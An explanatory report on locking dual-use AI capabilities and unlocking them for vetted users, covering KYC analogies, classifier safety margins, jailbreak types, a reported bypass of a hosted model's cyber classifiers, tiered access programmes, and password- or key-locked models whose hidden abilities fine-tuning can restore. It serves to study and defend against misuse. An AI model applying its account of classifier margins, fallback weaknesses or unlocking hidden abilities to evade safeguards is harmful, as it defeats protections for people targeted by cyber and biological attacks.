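# Unlocking restricted AI capabilities for verified users, tasks and places

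## Why some AI capabilities are locked by default

Some AI capabilities, known as dual-use capabilities, serve both lawful work and serious harm. A model that finds exploitable flaws in software helps a company repair its products, but it also helps a criminal break into them. A model with a virologist's knowledge can speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon. Developers of the most capable models increasingly block these capabilities for the general public and release them only to users whose identity, work or location they have verified. The default lock is the set of restrictions on everyone else. An unlock is a change in those restrictions after a check, and a gate is the whole arrangement, including the supervision that follows.

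By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) was describing the leading AI companies as converging on this practice. OpenAI was already running a vetting programme for cybersecurity users, and Anthropic was preparing one. The idea is older than either programme, and much of it comes from banks and from laboratories that sell synthetic DNA.

### One request, two users

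When OpenAI opened its pilot on 5 February 2026, it gave the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that this request could come from someone about to patch a program or someone about to attack it. The attacker may have copied the code from another company and still call it "my code". Both want the same answer, a list of flaws and their locations. The two cases differ in who owns the code and how the answer will be used, and the conversation can't establish either.

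Developers have tools for clearer cases. OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and runs automated monitors for suspicious activity. It concedes that restrictions on more ambiguous requests have long hindered good-faith work.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Wybitul places this question in a "grey zone", where the harmfulness of a request depends on who made it and for what purpose. A system that judges by content alone has to treat legitimate researchers and malicious users the same way. Refusing turns away the researchers (over-refusal), while answering helps the occasional malicious user (under-refusal). A patient adversary can exploit under-refusal by splitting a forbidden question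 into ordinary-looking pieces. A stricter filter reduces under-refusal but increases over-refusal.

Asking users for context is not enough, because they can easily make it up. Anyone can claim to be an authorised security tester. Wybitul reviews the existing safety methods with this problem in mind. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, removes it for legitimate users such as virologists too. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline requests, while safety classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Both respond to context, but most of that context comes from the user. Wybitul therefore treats resistance to jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get past safeguards, as a separate problem. Even a filter that nobody could trick could not verify the user's claims, and grey-zone cases depend on whether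 those claims are true.

This seems right, though a long record of conduct is harder to fake than a sentence in a request. Someone who has spent months maintaining a public software project through the same account has given some real evidence. But the AI developer can use that evidence only by looking beyond the request to the person or organisation behind it, which is already a step towards a gate.

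### How much is behind the lock

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence of the cyberattack risk from advanced AI models. Its researchers had three OpenAI models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the hardest such test the institute had built. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the model to find, and its security controls were stronger. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

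*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test. AISI spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the cost of running the model would deter almost nobody.

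AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures measure the models' underlying capability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. That capability is what matters when deciding who should have access to it. The attack may have been easier than a real one, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Even so, progress has been fast. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026.

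OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". AISI said its findings support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

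### From bank checks to structured access

Banks have long faced a similar problem. A transfer looks the same whether the money comes from wages or drug sales, so regulators require banks to find out about their customers under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. In practice, the bank examines identity documents and checks names against lists of known or suspected terrorists. It examines riskier customers more closely, for example by finding out who ultimately owns a company. It also keeps monitoring accounts after they are opened, because a customer who was honest at first may later break the law.

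DNA synthesis is a closer analogy to AI. Laboratories that make DNA to order serve ordinary research, but they could also supply someone making a biological weapon. Most leading firms check orders against the sequences of controlled pathogens, and US guidance recommends that they also check that the customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, applied this reasoning to AI, using DNA printing as a precedent. At the time, debate about dangerous AI research was mostly about which models and code laboratories should publish. Shevlane argued that this framing overlooked that software is both information people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer can let people use certain functions of the software without giving them a copy of it.

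The argument for lending a capability rests on the weaknesses of disclosing it. Shevlane saw no level of disclosure that would enable only the good uses of a dual-use technology. Microsoft researchers had run into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use of it. Disclosure is also irreversible, and recipients can pass the information on to people the developer would never have approved.

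Structured access, as Shevlane defined it, needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, when, where, why and how. Some are built into the software, and others are procedural. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could leave medical text in the training data but vet users and turn away those who want the model for that purpose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the restrictions or building a copy without them. Both sets work best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because anyone who has the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, can run and retrain it without the developer. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers used over the internet under rules that allowed some uses, banned others and left the rest to case-by-case review. The chapter already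 mentions different tiers of access for different kinds of user, monitoring, and cutting off users who break the rules.

Shevlane discussed at length the objection that such a system concentrates power in AI companies, which also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access, so companies need not decide alone, and that open release lets more people use a technology but gives the public no collective say over its use. The second point is fair, but it does little for a researcher whom a company has refused. The first depends on institutions that Shevlane could only propose.

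In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommended know-your-customer (KYC) checks as a way to avoid overly restricting science. A virologist who studies pathogens would get dual-use capabilities after verification, while safeguards would stay in place for recently created anonymous accounts. They also expected identity checks to deter some malicious users from trying at all, and to help developers expel a customer who attempts a jailbreak without the same person soon returning under a new name. Their suggestion that safeguards could be removed for enterprise customers looks too loose, since a contract with a company is little evidence of the intentions of each employee who uses the AI. They class training models to refuse harmful requests as a tame technical problem, but validating KYC information as a "wicked" one, meaning open-ended and without clear criteria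 for success.

Wybitul proposes a more granular system that would refuse grey-zone requests by default and unlock them by subject. In an illustrative scheme for pathogen biology, users would need no check for basic knowledge, proof of identity for CRISPR gene-editing protocols, and a biosafety certification for the question about viral surface proteins. Wybitul estimates that commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per user.

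The case for the scheme differs between over-refusals and under-refusals. Where a developer already refuses a request, Wybitul argues, offering verification can only help legitimate users, who can ignore the offer and be no worse off. Safety need not suffer either if the check is strict enough, though the argument depends heavily on that condition. Reducing under-refusals burdens users more, because the developer has to require verification for material that is now open. Wybitul estimates that requiring it for every pathogen-related query would add friction to 0.85% of queries, an upper bound for biology. For comparison, one existing classifier system wrongly refuses about 0.5%. The 0.85% figure somewhat understates the burden, since the friction would fall almost entirely on people who work with pathogens. Nobody had tested the framework when Wybitul published it.

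For cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), published by the think tank IAPS, proposed "differential access", which would give defenders a deliberate advantage over attackers. Controls would depend on risk, with lower-risk capabilities promoted openly and medium-risk ones distributed under control to chosen defenders. In a 2026 follow-up in Lawfare, the group complained that neither Anthropic's small circle of users nor OpenAI's broader, graduated scheme came with a concrete plan for turning access into defence at the organisations that need it most.

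### The stages of a gate

Seven stages recur in these proposals, whatever the subject: default lock, claim, evidence, decision, unlock, monitoring and withdrawal. For example, when a university virologist asks a model for help with surface proteins, the default lock applies first, and the system refuses the question or passes it to a less capable model (known as fallback). The virologist then makes a claim about identity, employer and purpose, and supports it with evidence such as a passport or a biosafety certificate. Someone at the developer, or an automated process, decides whether to approve the request. If it is approved, the unlock gives the virologist fewer blocks, another model or both, perhaps for virology alone.

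After that, the developer monitors the account. Like a bank, it can look for abrupt changes in activity, a change of owner and connections from sanctioned countries. It can also compare the virologist's requests with the stated purpose. The developer withdraws access if the requests don't match that purpose, or if the capability turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought.

Evidence seldom supports the whole of a user's claim. A passport establishes the user's name but not their purpose. A biosafety certificate is better because it shows that an institution once trusted its holder with dangerous material, but it is still evidence about the past. Some gates accept an attestation, a formal statement by the user that a condition is met, and if the developer never checks it, the evidence stage verifies nothing. Only the monitoring stage shows what the user does with the capability,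 and it happens after access has been granted.

### When unlocking pays

What a check must achieve depends on the chance p that a given user is malicious, the benefit B of serving a legitimate user, and the harm H from serving a malicious one. B and H count only the benefit and harm that unlocking adds. If an attacker could get the same help from a freely downloadable model, H is small even if the capability is frightening.

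Unlocking brings an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected harm of p × H. It pays when the benefit is larger, that is, when

p/(1 − p) < B/H.

The left side is the odds that the user is malicious. A check changes those odds in a way that follows from Bayes' rule. Among the applicants who pass, the odds of malice equal the original odds multiplied by

(share of malicious applicants who pass) / (share of legitimate applicants who pass).

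A check that both groups pass equally often has a ratio of 1 and achieves nothing, however much paperwork it involves.

An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. Of 10,000 applicants, 10 are malicious. The check stops 90% of the malicious ones and, by mistake, 5% of the rest. One malicious user gets in, and the developer refuses about 500 legitimate ones. The odds of malice start at 1 to 999. The check multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, which leaves odds of roughly 1 to 9,490 among those admitted. The best policy then depends on how large H is compared with B:

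| Policy | Legitimate users served | Malicious users served | Best policy when H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock for everyone | 9,990 | 10 | below about 56 × B |
| Unlock after the check | about 9,490 | 1 | between about 56 × B and 9,490 × B |
| Keep locked for everyone | 0 | 0 | above about 9,490 × B |

If unlocked access is worth $1,000 to a legitimate user, the check is the best policy when each malicious user would do between about $56,000 and $9.5 million in harm. Below that range, turning away 500 legitimate users loses more value than excluding nine attackers prevents in harm. Above it, the one attacker who passes the check does more harm than access is worth to the nearly 9,500 legitimate users who also pass. How strict the check must be to meet Wybitul's condition therefore depends on H, the harm per malicious user.

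H grows with capability. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but its successors always did, so a check that was adequate for Sol may be far too weak for them. If H rose to $50 million in the example, the total lock would again be the better policy, unless the developer could improve the check to stop 99% of malicious applicants while still refusing only 5% of the rest. B also grows, because defenders gain from the same improvement, but the follow-up in Lawfare gives reason to doubt that B keeps pace with H by itself.

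Attackers also adapt to the check. The 90% figure in the example describes applicants who had not yet studied the check, and it falls once attackers learn which documents get through or buy an approved user's account. If half of the malicious applicants pass, five get in, and the highest harm at which the check is still worthwhile drops from $9.5 million to $1.9 million. Banks have faced the same problem for decades. When US law required them to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits into smaller sums, so legislators made the splitting itself a crime. Adaptation can also help the developer if, as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect, the prospect of an identity check keeps some attackers from applying.

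H is a single value, but the harm it represents varies widely between malicious users. A state intelligence service can do more damage with an unlocked model than a bored teenager can, and it is also better at producing a convincing employer and a clean passport. The malicious users who pass verification are therefore likely to be more dangerous than the average malicious applicant, and a developer who plans for the average will require too little evidence. Monitoring users and withdrawing access can reduce H after a wrong decision, but only if the developer notices before the damage is done, which at Zero Energy's fastest pace means within a little over five hours.

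## How a hosted model is locked, and what unlocking changes

Anthropic and OpenAI use both refusal training and safety classifiers to lock their hosted models, which run on the companies' own servers. An unlock may loosen only one of the two, in which case approved users still get refusals they expected it to remove.

### The path of one request

Suppose a security engineer asks a model for a proof of concept, a program that demonstrates a published flaw in a web framework. Engineers use these programs to check that a fix works.

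The service first looks up the account. OpenAI has three settings for cybersecurity: the default lock, a looser setting for members of its trusted access programme, now called Daybreak, and a stricter one for accounts it considers risky. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an administrator at a member company still has to enable the looser setting for particular people or projects. Some users must also switch it on before they send a request, and they get the default lock if they forget.

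Classifiers come next, and both companies use them to screen messages in two steps, presumably because reading every message carefully would cost too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a probe that checks all traffic. This small detector reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added imitation jailbreaks and attacks from automated red-teamers, which are AI systems that act as attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own with software tools, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

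OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Fast classifiers check only whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry. If any of them flags the conversation, a slower model called a safety reasoner classifies any threat the answer poses and blocks the answer if the threat is high-risk. For users outside the access programmes, it also blocks dual-use work such as developing exploit chains or troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

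If the request gets through, the model's refusal training determines whether it writes the program, declines, or offers something safer, such as a scanner that detects vulnerable versions of the framework. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two would be less likely to miss the same request.

Finally, a classifier checks the answer. OpenAI's detectors monitor Astra's activations while it generates the answer. If harmful content seems likely, the system pauses the output and runs a separate check, which either ends the answer or lets it continue. The stages overlap because activations reflect both the request and the answer so far.

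On a long task, classifiers may stop a model only after it has begun the work. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Each attempt could run to 300 turns, so the system usually stopped the work early.

### Blocks and fallbacks

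When a filter flags a request, the service may simply block it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reproduces the notice that an engineer with an ordinary account might have received in May 2026. It warned of a possible cybersecurity risk and advised the user to rephrase the request or apply for trusted access. Advice to rephrase helps an honest user who worded a request clumsily, but it also helps an attacker who is testing what the filter allows.

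Anthropic mostly uses fallback for Fable 5. When it launched the model on 9 June 2026, it had Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, answer the requests that Fable's classifiers caught. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. In Anthropic's early data, fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's apps notify users when it happens. If programmers connect their own software to Fable, caught requests are blocked by default and return a code for the reason, but the programmers can choose fallback instead.

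How much a user loses in the fallback from Fable to Opus 4.8 depends on the task. Anthropic's tests compare Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, which is Fable without these safeguards. In one test, the models had to build exploits from known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce an old flaw from a short description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. A defender who only needs to confirm a known flaw may therefore lose little, but anyone who needs a working exploit loses most of Fable's ability to build one. Opus 4.8 also has its own cyber safeguards, so ordinary users may get less help than they would expect from its scores.

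Those safeguards are weaker, which makes the fallback model a target. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the later Fable 5.1, notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. But Anthropic already offers its Opus models to everyone, so an attacker who breaks one through Fable gains nothing that a direct attack on Opus would not have given. The arrangement depends on each new Opus model still being weak enough for general release.

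### The safety margin

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's cyber classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities, which might be defensive. Because no classifier separates harmless requests from dangerous ones perfectly, Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that it expects to be harmless, and calls these extra blocks a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

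The margin also protects against jailbreaks, and a simplified model makes the reason clear. Imagine that a classifier gives each request a danger score and blocks every score of t or more. Truly dangerous requests start at a higher score, h, so the margin is

m = h − t.

A jailbreak disguises a request and lowers its score by d. A dangerous request that would otherwise score h gets through only if its lowered score, h − d, is below the threshold t. This means d must be greater than the margin m = h − t.

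Suppose a classifier scores requests by how dangerous they seem and blocks any that score 50 or more. Only requests that score 80 or more are dangerous. A jailbreak that lowers the score by 20 points would bring a request from 80 to 60, and the classifier would still block it. The same jailbreak would bring a request from 65 to 45 and get it through, but that request was never dangerous. If the developer had set the threshold at 70 to block fewer harmless requests, the jailbreak would have let the dangerous request through too.

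Real jailbreaks lower some requests' scores more than others. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests in the margin or sometimes ambiguous ones, from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class. In the simplified model, a universal jailbreak has a large d for every request in the class, so the margin does not stop it. The margin also doesn't help when the classifier mistakenly gives an undisguised dangerous request a score of 40.

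A case in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to explain the distinction to outsiders. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one instance, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks. Anthropic then found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These results suggest that the researchers had reached only into the margin.

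Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but comparing Fable with weaker models is the right test because it isolates the harm that the bypass added. The case also shows a drawback of wide margins. If a developer blocks more harmless requests, people will find more harmless bypasses, and anyone who doesn't know which requests are dangerous will see each one as a failure of the lock.

Anthropic closed the gap with a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to paddo, cyber safeguards also made Fable 5.1 score 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity in Terminal-Bench, a test of general work at a computer's command line.

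The developer can narrow a margin as well as widen it. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had cut its biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change gave users a substantially different service under the same model name.

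### One set of weights or two

Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Anthropic releases the model to the public as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic kept this design in November 2026, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described the two as one underlying model.

Because the lock consists largely of classifiers for particular subjects, Anthropic can open it one subject at a time. It lifted the cyber safeguards for the first users of Mythos 5, who were members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical infrastructure. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for biology researchers and leave the cyber ones in place.

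Lifting the classifiers doesn't change the model's own training. Anthropic tested both versions with harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of them and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error, so vetted users don't get a model that is generally more willing to do harm. In cybersecurity, though, training alone seems to restrain Mythos very little, since it built all those Firefox exploits with the safeguards off. Nearly all of Anthropic's protection against cyber misuse must therefore come from the classifiers.

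OpenAI relies more on refusal training, and it trained separate models that refuse less. In May 2026 it gave a limited group of defenders a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had trained mainly to be more permissive on security tasks. OpenAI did not expect this model to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5, or to beat it on every test.

With GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026, OpenAI also tried to add skill. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company took GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, and trained it further in finding unknown flaws and developing chains of exploits. The new model beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on a test called ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because its reports were sometimes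 shorter and less detailed. It also did worse on ExploitBench with the usual limit of 300 turns, although the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that worked together as an attack, and reported them to Google.

If the public and restricted versions share weights, vetted users can have the newest model on release day, and the developer can withdraw the unlock by turning the classifiers back on. But an attacker who defeats the classifiers gets nearly everything, and a thief who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos. If the restricted version is trained separately, an outsider who gets past the public version's classifiers still faces a model that refuses. However, this requires a second round of training, and the restricted model is soon outdated. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was far better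 at cyber tasks than Sol, 24 days after it announced GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI uses both designs. Daybreak has two tiers, Blue for most defensive work and Red for advanced security testing. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Blue* lists the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol as that tier's default model, with different safeguards, while *Daybreak Red* lists GPT-5.6-Cyber. Comparing the two tiers gives some idea of what the classifiers do and what the training does.

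### One flaw, three levels of access

In May 2026, OpenAI illustrated its access levels with an already public flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The request was the same as the engineer's above, to write a proof of concept and document it.

With an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 either triggered the warning notice or declined to write the exploit and offered defensive help, such as a scanner and an explanation of how to fix the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote a vulnerable practice server, the exploit and the instructions, and offered to add a fixed version for comparison.

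OpenAI then asked for a test of the exploit against a live system at a given internet address. GPT-5.5 now declined even with trusted access, and suggested ways for users to check systems they owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and reported that it had broken into a test service.

| Access level | Write an exploit for practice | Use it on a live system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ordinary account | Declines, offers defensive help | Not shown |
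| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Complies | Declines, offers safe checks |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not shown | Complies |

The line between the upper two levels is sensible because an exploit aimed at a live address might harm someone, while one on a practice server won't. But the request included no proof that the user owned the address. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied because OpenAI had already vetted the customer, so that vetting has to make up for the missing proof of ownership and anything else the request doesn't establish.

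By November 2026, OpenAI was recommending that newly approved companies use the same React request to test their access. It warned that success was "not a guaranteed response" and that a refusal did not prove that access was missing. Trained refusals are probabilistic, so a correctly unlocked account can still be refused.

### What each layer stops

In August 2026, OpenAI put numbers on the difference between its tiers. It built a test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, made up of requests for things such as exploit chains, ways around login checks and ways to gain higher privileges on a system. The score is the share of requests that a model completes:

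| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default lock | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the classifiers around Sol, which raised the test score by half a percentage point. Separate training added the other 93 points. The test can't establish that the classifiers have almost no effect.

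A request succeeds only if the model is willing to answer and the classifiers let the exchange through. So

completion rate = (share the model is willing to answer) × (share of those that the classifiers allow).

If Blue really removes the classifiers, its 2.0% is the share of requests that Sol answers without them. The default figure of 1.5% then means that the classifiers allowed three quarters of those requests and stopped one quarter. The test can't show how many of the other 98% the classifiers would have stopped, because Sol refuses those even when the classifiers are removed.

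The classifiers matter more when somebody tries to get around the model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol refused only 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 91.5% for Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without its production classifiers and used prompts built to defeat earlier models, so Sol would do better against ordinary traffic. Still, the training that stopped 98% of plain requests failed to stop about two in five of the disguised ones. A determined attacker will disguise their requests, so the classifiers are no longer redundant in that case.

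On more ordinary security work, the classifiers did nearly all the blocking. In September 2026 OpenAI published completion rates for several kinds of defensive task, with and without Blue. The last column below is calculated from those rates. It gives the share of the work a model would do under Blue that the default lock prevents:

| Task | Model | Default lock | Daybreak Blue | Held back by the default lock |
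|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% | 94% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% | 97% |
| Simulated attacks (red-teaming) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% | 88% |
| Simulated attacks (red-teaming) | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% | 90% |
| Advanced requests (August test) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 2.0% | 25% |

Blue also raised both models to 100% on finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. This makes a big difference to a team that repairs its own software, which the August test doesn't measure.

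This is because OpenAI designed the August test to show how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses, so it filled the test with requests that other models turn down. One sample it published with the results was a request for a tool to get round password protection on a Mac and read a browser's stored cookies, with no indication of whose Mac it was or why anyone needed the tool. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while Sol, Sol with Blue and GPT-5.5-Cyber all declined. A defender reviewing code or investigating a break-in rarely needs to ask for anything like that.

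Astra with Blue completed 3.5% of the same requests, which OpenAI calls consistent with its aim of supporting authorised defence while blocking activity outside the tier's scope. That is reasonable for the Mac request, but professional testers whose authorised work includes exploit chains will find Blue almost as restrictive as no access at all, so they need Red. The test measures willingness to answer, so the 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber does not mean that 95% of its answers would work.

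### What Daybreak Blue leaves in place

OpenAI describes Blue somewhat inconsistently. Its August announcement says that system-level safeguards screen cybersecurity requests and can block legitimate work, and that Blue "removes those guardrails". On its help page, OpenAI warns that Daybreak does not remove all safeguards or refusals, and that other safeguards, usage policies and access restrictions still apply. An OpenAI help page from August also promised "more precise safeguards", which suggests that safeguards are adjusted more than removed.

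Part of the conflict disappears if "those guardrails" means only the filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Blue could remove these and leave the biology classifiers, account monitoring and the model's own refusals in place. But the Astra system card says the access programmes allow narrowly scoped dual-use help, keep cyber-specific blocks and never permit the highest-risk categories, which would mean that Blue loosens the cyber filters without removing them. This reading is better because it comes from the more detailed document and matches what customers are told when they ask why a request failed. It also makes the calculation for Sol above approximate, since some refusals under Blue may come from a remaining filter.

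What Blue unlocks has also changed with each generation of models. By late November 2026, it reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and on the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Astra kept its standard safeguards under Blue unless the user's organisation also had approval for Red, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red. OpenAI measured the 92% in the table with Blue, but at that point a customer with Blue alone could not get the service it describes from Astra. The most permissive model, GPT-6 Cyber, needed a separate approval on top of Red. Knowing that an account "has Daybreak" is therefore not enough to tell which restrictions apply, because they depend on the tier, the model and the switch.

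### Tightening the lock for flagged users

OpenAI can also make a model more cautious than the default. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes training the model so that the boundary between what it answers and what it refuses can be shifted. For accounts OpenAI considers high-risk, the stricter setting rules out most of the dual-use cyber help an ordinary user would get. The monitoring systems also use more context for these users, which makes it easier to spot a harmful project split into innocent-looking pieces.

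An account can receive this treatment because of its behaviour. OpenAI looks for signs such as repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, and reviews suspicious accounts automatically and sometimes by hand. It can then add monitoring, tighten the blocks, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the whole product.

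An unverified security researcher may leave the same record as an attacker, which makes it hard to judge accounts by their conduct. OpenAI concedes that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool" that will catch some valuable defensive work, so it lets researchers avoid this by proving who they are through the access programme. An attacker may instead open a new account, which starts again at the default lock unless OpenAI can connect it with the old one.

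The adjustable boundary also blurs the difference between the two designs, because one set of weights contains more than one level of refusal. In principle, a developer could use the same method to loosen a model for vetted users, which would reduce the need for a separate Cyber model. Loosening a model this way would be much riskier than tightening it, because anyone who tricked a public model into the looser setting would have the unlocked model without passing any check. Tricking Astra out of its stricter setting only returns a user to the boundary that applies to everyone.

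## Locks built into a model's weights

The locks described so far work only while the developer runs the model, so they fail if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Even on the developer's servers, a classifier leaves the capability in the model, so a jailbreak may still unlock it. Researchers have therefore tried to build the lock into the weights. Some train a model to use a capability only when it receives a secret key. Others confine the capability to a part of the network that the developer can delete, or add it afterwards as a separate module for approved users.

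### Training a model to respond to a key

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, had a different purpose in mind. They wanted to know whether safety testers could uncover abilities that a model was hiding, so they built models with hidden abilities. For each training problem they collected a good answer from a strong model and a poor one from a weak model. They paired the good answer with the problem plus a password, and the poor answer with the problem alone. Training on both kinds of pair minimises the sum of two losses:

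L = L(key) + L(no key)

L(key) = −log P(strong answer | key, problem)

L(no key) = −log P(weak answer | problem)

P is the probability the model gives to an answer, so each loss is small when the model makes the intended answer likely.

In the programming test, the locked model had 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). Without the password, it imitated a model with 1 billion parameters. With the password, it was meant to match the work of a well-trained coding model of its own size.

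Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one ability also unlocked others, including some behind different passwords. Anyone who has the weights of such a model can therefore unlock its hidden abilities without the password.

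*SudoLM* turned the idea into access control. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, used a key of ten random tokens (words or fragments of words), which an approved user puts in front of a question. They trained the model on pairs of answers, a preferred one and a rejected one. For a question on a locked subject, the detailed answer is preferred if the key is present and a refusal is preferred if it is missing. The loss for each pair is

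−log σ(m), where m = β × [log(f(preferred)/f₀(preferred)) − log(f(rejected)/f₀(rejected))].

Here f is the probability an answer has under the model in training, f₀ is its probability under the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ converts m into a number between 0 and 1. At the start m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Once the model has shifted far enough towards the preferred answer for m to reach 3, the loss is about 0.05. The full objective is again a sum,

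L = L(privileged) + L(public),

with one term for locked subjects when the key is present and one for ordinary questions. The training data also include locked questions without the key, although the published formula gives them no term of their own.

Liu and colleagues tested models with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters. When medicine was the locked subject, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.5 on medical questions with the key, slightly more than the 91.8 it reached after ordinary training on the same material. Without the key, it refused to answer. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 65.2 to 63.9.

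The models refused less consistently when the locked subject was facts about invented authors. The published precision and recall imply that the 8-billion-parameter model answered about 43 of the 400 locked questions (11%) without the key, and the 13-billion-parameter model answered about 5 of them. In the medical test, the 8-billion-parameter model answered only about 0.5% of locked questions without the key.

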